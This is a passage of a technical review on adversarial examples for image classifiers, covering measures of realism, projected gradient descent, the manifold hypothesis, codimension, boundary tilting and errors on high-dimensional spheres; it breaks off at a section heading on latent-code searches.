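# Realistic and unrealistic adversarial inputs: measuring how far a counterexample lies from the training data

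## What makes an adversarial input realistic

An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although its correct label is clear. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images that a neural network misclassified only after a change too small for a person to notice. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a grid of pixel values and return a label such as "dog" or "8". When a classifier fails on an altered image, people often ask whether the image is realistic, meaning whether anything like it could reach the model outside the test that produced it. The word "realistic" has several meanings, and an image can be realistic in one sense but not another.

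A classifier can misread a scanned handwritten 8 when some pixels are lightened and others darkened in a pattern that looks like random noise. Another way to fool it is to change the shape of the figure, for instance by removing its tail. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) fooled their classifiers with both kinds of image, which they produced from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. A person still reads an 8 in both cases, but only the 8 without a tail is one that someone might have written, because the noise also changes background pixels that are blank in every genuine scan.

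### How an attack alters an image

A classifier treats an image with $n$ pixel values as a point in $n$-dimensional space, and altering the image moves the point. The perturbation, $\delta$, is the list of changes to the pixel values. A norm measures the size of the perturbation as a single number. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, while the Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the old point and the new one. An attacker must keep the perturbation's size within a limit called the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$.

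Budgets vary with the images. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the most common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in the maximum norm. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also used it in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Stutz and colleagues allowed 0.3 on handwritten characters, which is a visible change. But nearly every pixel in such images is either ink or blank paper, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defended a budget of 0.25 on similar images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing that people read them without difficulty.

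The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The attack keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back within that limit. Stutz and colleagues ran a variant of this update for up to 40 iterations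 from each of five random starting points, and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images whose predicted label the attack changes.

The budget keeps the altered image close to the original, but the formula contains nothing about what real images look like. Closeness stands in for "a person would still give it the same label". Mądry and colleagues chose their budget for that purpose and called for better notions of perceptual similarity. The stand-in can fail when an attacker reshapes a 5 until it is more likely to be a 6. A classifier that answers "6" is then right, so the image is not an adversarial example. The broader term "counterexample" covers any input on which a model fails, whether an attacker, a testing tool or chance produced it.

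### The data distribution and the training set

To judge whether an input is realistic, we need something to compare it with, and people easily confuse two candidates. The data distribution is the process that produces training and test examples. For scanned forms, this process includes everyone who might fill in a form, the pens they use and the scanner. Nobody knows it in full. Its support is the region of input space where it can produce examples. If the scanner always leaves a certain background pixel blank, an image with a mark on that pixel lies outside the support and has zero probability, as Stutz and colleagues point out.

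The training set is a finite sample from the data distribution, so an ordinary input can lie far from every training example. Szegedy and colleagues gave the example of a familiar object seen from a new viewpoint. Its pixels differ greatly from those of every training photograph, but its label is the same.

New data almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of its members and the usual boundary between interpolation and extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued from theory and experiment that, for data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull. Being outside is therefore no evidence that an input is strange, but its distance from the hull may be more informative. *Deep Learning Generalization and the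 Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compared CIFAR-10 with a version whose pixels were randomly shuffled. Test images lay outside the hull in both versions, but the unshuffled images lay much closer to it.

### The manifold hypothesis

Most possible combinations of pixels look like static, so photographs must occupy a very small part of the space of all images. Under the manifold hypothesis, this part is, or lies near, a manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent inside a larger space. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, state the hypothesis as $P(X \in M) = 1$, where $X$ is a random example and $M$ is the manifold. A looser version allows the data to lie near $M$. Around any point of the manifold, $d$ coordinates are enough to fix a position on it, fewer than the $p$ dimensions of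 the surrounding space. The number $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. For example, a loosely rolled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two in three-dimensional space. Two points on neighbouring layers can be close in a straight line but far apart along the paper.

An input is on-manifold if it lies on this surface and off-manifold otherwise. *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020) illustrates the difference with two frames from a film of a dog walking in a park. The frames have similar pixels and both look real, but some images within the same distance do not. Distance alone therefore doesn't show whether a change moves an image along the manifold or off it.

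Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* that the hypothesis is controversial, but they repeat two observations in its favour. First, small changes of contrast or brightness turn one natural image into another, so natural images have natural neighbours. Second, random pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture, so the distribution of natural images must be highly concentrated.

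Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of several datasets. On a surface, or manifold, of dimension $d$, the number of data points within a radius $r$ of a given point grows roughly as $r^d$, so they could estimate $d$ from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, the estimate was between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they made images of known dimension with a generative model, a network that builds an image from a short list of numbers called a latent code. When they let only ten of those numbers vary, the estimates were around ten. This supports the method but cannot prove that real photographs lie on a manifold, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge.

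Image data may also lie on several separate manifolds rather than one. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that common image datasets fall into disconnected pieces that roughly match the class labels, and that in nearly all of these datasets the intrinsic dimension differs between classes. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) treats the union of separate manifolds as a generalisation of the original manifold hypothesis. If the union hypothesis is correct, an image can lie between two classes and be off-manifold for both.

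### Four meanings of "realistic"

A realistic adversarial input may mean one that a person can label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently assign it a label from the task's domain. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will still label it as an animal. Riccio and Tonella used this definition to compare automatic validity checks with human judgement.

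Realism is different from validity. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) takes an input to be realistic if it is a plausible sample from a given distribution, so realism depends on which distribution is chosen. A small grey image of a digit is realistic as a member of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, but unrealistic as a photograph of the natural world. Theis adds that no formal notion of realism is widely accepted. Riccio and Tonella note in a footnote that people may still recognise a digitally modified dog as an animal even when the picture looks extremely unrealistic. Such a picture is valid despite being unrealistic. A genuine scan of handwriting can also be realistic but invalid, if nobody can read it.

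Other people call an input realistic if it is near known data. This depends on the training set and the chosen measure of distance, and even a perfectly good photograph can be far from the training data. Finally, "realistic" can mean that someone could produce the input and get it to the model. Riccio and Tonella observe that pixel-level corruptions are rare in the field unless a camera malfunctions, and consider them more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, since an attacker who can edit the file can corrupt the pixels directly.

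The four questions can have almost any combination of answers. The table applies them to a classifier of animal photographs. Its last row comes from an experiment in which Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned some class a probability above 90%. With ordinary networks, the result still looked like noise. Such an image is a counterexample but not an adversarial example, because it has no correct label.

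| Input | Can a person label it? | Is it a plausible sample? | Is it near a training example, in pixels? | Who could produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photograph with faint noise added | Yes | To the eye, yes | Yes, within the budget | Anyone who can edit the file |
| Dog picture with obvious digital edits | Yes | No | Depends on the edits | Anyone who can edit the file |
| Dog from an angle missing from the training set | Yes | Yes | Often not | Anyone with a camera |
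| Genuine photograph too blurred to make out | No | Yes | Depends on the photograph | Anyone with a camera |
| Noise that the network confidently labels "dog" | No | No | No | Anyone who can edit the file |

### Early explanations of adversarial examples

Researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples exist, as Salvatore and colleagues note in their review of the theories. The early explanations still shaped how people discuss realism, because each implies something about where adversarial examples lie relative to ordinary data.

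Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which have zero probability of being drawn at random from the real line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. This fits one of their results on MNIST, where perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made a small network misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. But the analogy doesn't explain how the pockets arise, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) asked why a network would learn anything so strange.

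Later measurements suggest that adversarial inputs do not lie in isolated pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the network's answer changes soonest. They then sampled random directions between these. The distance to the nearest change of label grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the errors fill large continuous regions close to natural images. Random noise can still miss these regions because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and on average under 2% of a random perturbation's squared length lies along those 50 directions.

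Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that linearity makes models vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$, so for a fixed $\epsilon$ the change grows with the number of pixels. With weights of equal size, the same $\epsilon$ changes the sum 192 times as much for an ImageNet photograph as for an MNIST digit. A single step of this kind, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues called the resulting images "unlikely to occur naturally" and valued them for the flaws they expose.

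Evidence from deep networks has weakened the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found strong non-linear behaviour even within small perturbations, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The dependence on dimension has better support. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026), the mean squared perturbation needed to fool a classifier fell about fifteenfold on one dataset as image size rose from 64 to 400. The study does not establish whether the root cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

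A third account, which Stutz and colleagues described as widely accepted in 2018, is that adversarial examples leave the data manifold. Training examples lie on the manifold and do little to constrain the network's behaviour elsewhere, so a small step off the manifold may be enough to change the answer. *GeoDetect* (2026) applies this idea to vision-language models, which relate images to text, and reports that attacks push a model's internal representation of an image in directions rarely seen in clean images. But there were early signs that the account is incomplete. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) found adversarial examples on the manifold itself in a simple synthetic dataset. The 8 without its tail poses the same difficulty, since it fools the classifier but is still a figure that somebody might write.

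## Adversarial examples that leave the data manifold

A noise-like perturbation seems to take an image off the data manifold, but this is hard to check for real photographs because nobody knows exactly where their manifold lies. Stutz and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset with a known manifold and measured how far adversarial examples lay from it. They then repeated the measurement on real handwriting, using an approximation of the manifold.

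### Measuring the distance to the manifold

The artificial dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts and draws it on a 28 × 28 pixel grid. Six numbers describe the transformation, two each for the shift and the shear and one each for the scale and the rotation. The possible images of a given letter and typeface therefore form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

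To find out how far an adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ lies from this surface, Stutz and colleagues searched for the closest image on it. They kept the letter and typeface of the original image and adjusted the six numbers, $z$, until the program's output was as close as possible to the adversarial example:

$$\pi(\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{dec}(\tilde{z}), \qquad \tilde{z} = \arg\min_z \|\mathrm{dec}(z) - \tilde{x}\|_2$$

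Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the program that turns the numbers into an image, and $\pi(\tilde{x})$ is the projection of the adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ onto the manifold. The distance from $\tilde{x}$ to its projection, $\|\tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x})\|_2$, is zero if $\tilde{x}$ is on the manifold.

The 4,377 adversarial examples measured were clearly a nonzero distance from the manifold. The nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original test image, so this distance nearly equalled the length of the perturbation. If the perturbation had run partly along the manifold, some other image on it would have been closer than the original. The perturbations must therefore have been almost perpendicular to the manifold.

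No such program exists for real handwriting. On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each adversarial example. They took the 50 images nearest to the example and subtracted the original test image from each. The 50 differences span a flat plane of up to 50 dimensions through the original. They then used least squares to find the point on the plane closest to the adversarial example. The distance between the two again nearly equalled the length of the perturbation. The approximation is crude, but adversarial examples made by altering an image's latent code still lay closer to the plane than the other kind did.

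The result also held when the plane passed through the average of the 50 neighbours instead of the original image, and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, which keeps the Euclidean length of the perturbation small, also produced examples off the manifold. But the measurement cannot be used to detect attacks, because it requires the original image as well as the altered one.

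Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the right angle. Suppose that a well-trained network has the same loss, close to zero, everywhere on the manifold near an image. Moving along the manifold then leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold. The assumption fails near any image on the manifold that the network misclassifies. The argument also fits their maximum-norm attack only loosely, because that attack rescales each gradient component separately and so moves in a somewhat different direction.

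However, random noise would also have left the manifold almost at right angles. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) calculated in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that a random vector in $n$ dimensions is typically about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as its projection onto a $k$-dimensional plane. For a 50-dimensional plane in the 784 dimensions of an EMNIST image, this factor is about four, so by Pythagoras's theorem the component perpendicular to the plane is 97% as long as the vector. For the six-dimensional surface of FONTS, the figure is over 99%. The measurements show that these adversarial examples are off-manifold, but not that the networks are especially sensitive in off-manifold directions.

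### Why so many directions lead off the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) attributes much of the problem to codimension, the dimension $d$ of the input space minus the dimension $k$ of the manifold. If the ImageNet manifold has roughly 26 to 43 dimensions, as Pope and colleagues estimate, its codimension exceeds 150,000.

To withstand every perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$, a classifier must give the right label to every point within $\epsilon$ of the manifold. These points form a tube around it. The tube is $d$-dimensional however few dimensions the manifold has, just as a thin curve in ordinary space has a solid tube around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much of the tube lies within $\epsilon$ of a training example. For small enough $\epsilon$,

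$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}} \le \frac{N \epsilon^k}{V} \cdot \pi^{k/2} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(1 + c/2)}{\Gamma(1 + d/2)}$$

The balls have radius $\epsilon$ and are centred on the training examples. On the right, $N$ is the number of training examples, $V$ is the size of the manifold (its area if $k = 2$), $c = d - k$ is the codimension, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With $N$ fixed, the right side shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows.

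Suppose, for example, that the manifold is a plane and the training examples lie on a regular grid, just dense enough for the balls to cover the whole plane. The bound then simplifies to $\pi/d$, which is about 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.4% in 784. So even though the balls cover the manifold, they cover almost none of the tube around it.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect with networks that had to tell which of two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, a point came from. They then added more and more coordinates that were zero for every point, which raises the codimension without changing the task. The networks became steadily easier to fool. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, got almost all of the same adversarial examples right. High codimension therefore allows adversarial examples but doesn't make every classifier vulnerable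 to them. The comparison slightly favours the nearest-neighbour classifier, because the attacks were designed against the networks. An attack designed against nearest neighbours succeeded on MNIST, although its images began to look like digits of another class.

The same experiment gives a cleaner test of whether adversarial perturbations are perpendicular to the data manifold. With the circles in their own plane (codimension 1), 88% of the perturbations came within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% expected for random directions. At codimension 500 the share was 93%, but nearly every random direction would qualify there. Even the codimension 1 result could occur without a flaw in the classifier, because the other circle also lies in the perpendicular direction, so an ideal classifier would be most sensitive in that direction too.

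The volume calculation is also relevant to adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training examples. This teaches it about the balls around those examples but little about the rest of the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained networks on 450 points from two parallel planes, allowing perturbations of up to 1. Attacks with smaller perturbations still worked, and the size they needed fell as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped, mostly at low codimension. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the original 450 points made no errors.

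### Tilted boundaries

Codimension explains why a network has so much freedom away from the data, but not why the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, comes so close to the data. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proposes a mechanism for linear classifiers, whose decision boundaries are flat.

Take two classes of points in a plane, one at $x_1 = 1$ and the other at $x_1 = -1$, with $x_2 = 0$ for both. A classifier that looks at the sign of $x_1 + t x_2$ labels every point correctly, whatever the value of $t$. The distance from each point to the boundary, however, is

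$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

When $t = 0$, the boundary is vertical and lies between the classes at a distance of 1. When $t = 10$, it tilts until it is nearly parallel to the data, and the distance falls to about 0.1. The shortest path across the boundary then runs almost entirely in the $x_2$ direction, off the manifold. The tilt does not affect accuracy on the data, because the data do not vary in that direction.

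Real data usually vary a little in every direction, so a classifier can tilt its decision boundary to fit a few awkward training examples, giving large weights to directions in which the images hardly differ. Tanay and Griffin found that the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, controlled how much the boundary tilted. A strong penalty produced a classifier close to one that compares an image with the average of each class, and fooling it took large, visible changes. With a weak penalty, the boundary tilted to fit the training set, and much smaller changes could fool the classifier. Overfitting of this kind can therefore create off-manifold adversarial examples, at least in linear models.

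### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks, whose boundaries can bend. In their dimpled manifold model, the boundary first moves close to the entire image manifold during training, a phase they call clinging. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. If the manifold were a horizontal sheet, the boundary would run just beneath the cats and just above the dogs. Moving a cat image slightly downwards could make the network classify it as a dog, without bringing it any nearer to the real dogs elsewhere on the sheet.

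This would explain why the perturbations are small and look like noise. A change at right angles to the manifold need not contain any feature of the other class. Shamir and colleagues could watch both phases in two- and three-dimensional toy problems, but in high dimensions they had to rely on indirect evidence. While a network learned CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped during the first few passes through the training set and then fluctuated. That fits their model, but distance alone is weak evidence of the boundary's shape, and the distance was already small before training began.

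The model also explains a puzzling 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and others at MIT. They trained a new network only on adversarial examples, each labeled with the wrong class that the attack had targeted. The network still classified many ordinary test images correctly. In the picture of the sheet, the attack moves every cat below the boundary and every dog above it. The new network learns to label the lowered cats "dog" and the raised dogs "cat", so its boundary must pass above the lowered cats and below the raised dogs. The unaltered cats lie higher than the lowered ones and end up on the "cat" side.

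Shamir and colleagues then compared attacks on and off the manifold of real images. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a latent code and rebuilds it. They slightly changed each number in the code, one at a time, and the resulting changes in the rebuilt image gave directions that span a local plane. At every step of an attack, they projected the gradient either onto this plane or onto the directions perpendicular to it. The on-manifold attacks made changes with some visible meaning, such as shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it look more like a bird, while the off-manifold attacks added faint noise around the object.

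The two ratio columns in the table give the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its projection onto the plane, so a higher number means a direction closer to perpendicular. The last two columns compare the distance to the nearest adversarial example found with the distance for an unrestricted attack.

| Dataset | Pixel values | Dimensions of the plane | Ratio for a random vector | Ratio for an adversarial perturbation | Distance, on-manifold attack | Distance, off-manifold attack |
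|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

Attacks confined to the manifold had to go about four to six times as far, while attacks barred from moving along it had to go hardly any further. The ratio columns suggest a simpler explanation than the dimpled manifold, although these results look like strong support for it. If a network's output changes roughly linearly around an image, confining an attack to the plane should multiply the distance by about the ratio for the unrestricted perturbation, and it did. For a network equally sensitive in all directions, the multiplier would be the ratio for a random vector, which is of similar size. The adversarial perturbations were closer to perpendicular to the plane than random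 vectors only on CIFAR-10. On-manifold attacks had to go further chiefly because the manifold offers so few directions, which is the codimension argument again.

The approximation adds some uncertainty. The autoencoder's copy of an ImageNet image was at an average distance of 38.8 from the original, whereas the on-manifold attacks moved the image by only 0.85. The plane therefore gave directions in which to move the image but did not pass near it. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate the manifold's dimension.

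### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

All these accounts start from the data and describe what happens nearby, but Salvatore and colleagues started from the network. They define the "perceptual manifold" of a class as the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. Unlike the data manifold, which depends on the process that produces images, this set depends on the network's outputs, so it can consist mostly of images that no camera would take.

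To measure its dimension, they collected up to a million images from each set and calculated the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The numbers $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the sample along its principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in a single direction and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all directions. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of about 95%, the ratio was about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. For natural images of one class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances to the two nearest neighbours, gave an estimate of about 20. On ImageNet, the values were more than 130,000 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

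The participation ratio measures how evenly a sample spreads, which differs from dimension in the strict sense. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any image above the 90% threshold is surrounded by a small region of images that also exceed it. In that sense, every perceptual manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, even for a network that resists attack.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a widely spread set must come close to any given image, so that a photograph of a dog always has a confident "cat" in its neighbourhood. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

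$$\tfrac{1}{6}(D - d) + h^2, \qquad \text{where } h = \max\left(\sqrt{d/6} - r,\ 0\right)$$

The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In each of the $D - d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the point and the ellipsoid's centre differ by this amount, all of which counts towards the squared distance. In the other $d$ directions, the ellipsoid extends towards the point by its effective radius, $r$, leaving a gap $h$. With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

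That is still much too far for an adversarial example. A budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a squared distance of at most $3{,}072 \times (8/255)^2$, or about 3. In terms of distance rather than squared distance, the ellipsoid is about four times too far away. The formula also shows that a set must be large as well as high-dimensional to be close. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with a very small radius would have an expected squared distance of about 512, the same as between two random points. The participation ratio does not measure size, since it stays the same when every variance shrinks by the same factor.

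#### The test on 18 networks

If the argument is right, networks that resist attacks should have perceptual manifolds that are lower in dimension and lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, ranged from zero to over 70%. As predicted, the participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the squared distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold rose from near zero to about 600. In the most robust networks, a few classes with particularly low ratios even yielded recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

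The correlation is not perfect. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its ratio for the class "frog" was 3,016, almost as high as that of a network with no robustness. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Standard networks often give correct test images a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks usually give them 60 to 70%. A robust network's perceptual manifold therefore contains only images to which it assigns an unusually high probability, and this alone could well make the manifold smaller and more distant.

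#### The effect of starting from noise

The sampling method is a more serious problem. Each sampled image starts as uniform noise, which varies equally in all directions, and gradient steps then raise the probability of the chosen class. A million uniform noise images have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the reported 3,060 is roughly what the calculation would give without the gradient steps.

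Salvatore and colleagues also found that images sampled from standard networks have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and that their variance in most directions is near 0.1, close to the 1/12 of uniform noise. A standard network becomes confident after the image has changed so little that it keeps nearly all the statistics of the noise it started from.

The robust networks started from the same noise and ended with a ratio of about 250, so starting from noise does not force the ratio to be high. Their images had to move much further and stopped resembling noise. The ratio therefore partly reflects how far the images moved. This weakens the test on the 18 networks, because the dimension and the distance come from the same paths and would be correlated even if the geometric argument were wrong.

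Starting from natural images would separate the two. Salvatore and colleagues measured the distance this way, moving images of other classes towards "truck", and found slightly shorter distances that ranked the networks in much the same way. They did not repeat the estimate of dimension. For a standard network, the images would hardly move, so they would probably keep the low ratio of natural images. The figure of 3,060 is best read as a result about noise. For almost any noise image and any chosen class, there is a nearby image that a standard network confidently assigns to that class. This is a striking failure, but it does not establish that the spread of the set causes adversarial examples near photographs.

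### Image size and vulnerability

If the number of off-manifold directions matters, larger images should be easier to attack. Comparisons between datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cannot test this, because the datasets differ in much more than image size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They used three tasks: recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food, and identifying which of ten image generators made a picture. They trained 192 networks using four designs, each in a standard version and three defended ones.

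For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly, then compared the most robust network at each image size. Between the smallest and largest images, the required change fell fifteenfold for seeds, as mentioned earlier, about sixfold for food, and more than twentyfold for the image generators. The trend also held at other success rates and when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, which at the largest size took between two and four times the mean squared change on average.

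These figures are averages per pixel value, and a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many pixel values as a 64 × 64 one. Multiplying by the number of values gives the squared length of the whole perturbation. In Euclidean distance, the most robust networks for the largest images withstood perturbations roughly 1.3 to 2.7 times as long as those for the smallest. Some undefended networks became weaker by both measures, including a ResNet-50 on the image-generator task that could be fooled with less than a hundredth of the change per pixel value. The average per value is the better guide to what a person would notice, because enlarging an image and its perturbation together increases the total distance but leaves the average unchanged. Large images are therefore easier to attack when perturbations are measured by visibility, but not in general when they are measured by distance in pixel space.

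Several theorems predict that adversarial examples become unavoidable in high dimensions, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether one of them could explain the trend. It gives a lower bound on the probability that an image is either misclassified already or can be pushed across the boundary:

$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n \gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, $\gamma$ is the mean squared change per value, and $U$ is the highest density the class reaches in image space. If $U$ stays below a fixed limit as $n$ grows, the bound approaches 1 for any $\gamma > 0$.

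But real classes occupy tiny volumes, so their density is very high. If a class fits inside a volume of $e^{-\lambda n}$, then $U$ is at least $e^{\lambda n}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing for large images unless $\gamma$ is greater than $\lambda/\pi$. For the seed photographs, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated an average $\lambda$ of 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. Even the lower value would require $\gamma$ to exceed 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the range from black to white. Actual attacks needed between a ten-thousandth and a millionth. The volume estimates are rough because they rely on artificially varied copies of a few hundred photographs per class, but the gap is too wide for this to affect the conclusion.

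There is also direct evidence that adding pixels does not by itself make a classifier easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took about the same average change per pixel at both sizes. The effect of a perturbation on a weighted sum grows with the number of pixels, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, but the sum itself grows in the same proportion. In another example, with 100 × 100 pixels, the left half of every image was random noise and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The linear classifier ignored the noise, and the only way to change its answer was to visibly shift the right half to grey and past it.

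The two sets of experiments differ in what the additional pixels contain. Interpolation enlarges a digit without adding detail, while a higher-resolution photograph has fine texture that the small version lacks. A network can learn to use that texture even if people ignore it. The results for image generators fit this explanation. Telling generators apart probably depends on faint traces in the picture, and the change an attacker needed fell most steeply on that task.

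## Adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold

An attack can follow the data manifold exactly only if the manifold's shape is known, so Gilmer and colleagues used spheres. They trained networks to tell whether a point came from a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. Moving a point along its sphere keeps it on the manifold and leaves its true label unchanged.

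Their attack looks for the point $\hat{x}$ with the highest loss on the same sphere as the original point $x$:

$$\max_{\hat{x}} L(\theta, \hat{x}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x}\|_2 = \|x\|_2$$

The attack takes up to 1,000 gradient steps. Each step moves the point slightly off the sphere, so the attack then rescales it to put it back. To find errors close to the starting point, it stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer.

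One network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new random points. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Since these errors lie on the manifold, the off-manifold account cannot explain them.

Errors can be this rare and still lie close to most points because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is near its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. An error region around the pole must therefore reach almost to the equator to cover even 1% of the surface. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that no other region of the same size lies further away on average, and Gilmer and colleagues used this result to derive a limit for classifiers. If a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere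 in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore little more than doubles the distance. Networks of three different designs all came close to the limit.

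The limit applies only to networks that make some errors. One network that Gilmer and colleagues studied had an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, so they could check every axis. Trained on an unlimited supply of points, it separated the spheres perfectly. Trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but its boundary was wrong along more than half of the 500 axes.

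On MNIST, a network's error rate does not explain how close its errors are to the digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Because the MNIST data manifold is unknown, the search for errors could not be restricted to it, and many of these errors may lie off it.

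### Searching over latent codes

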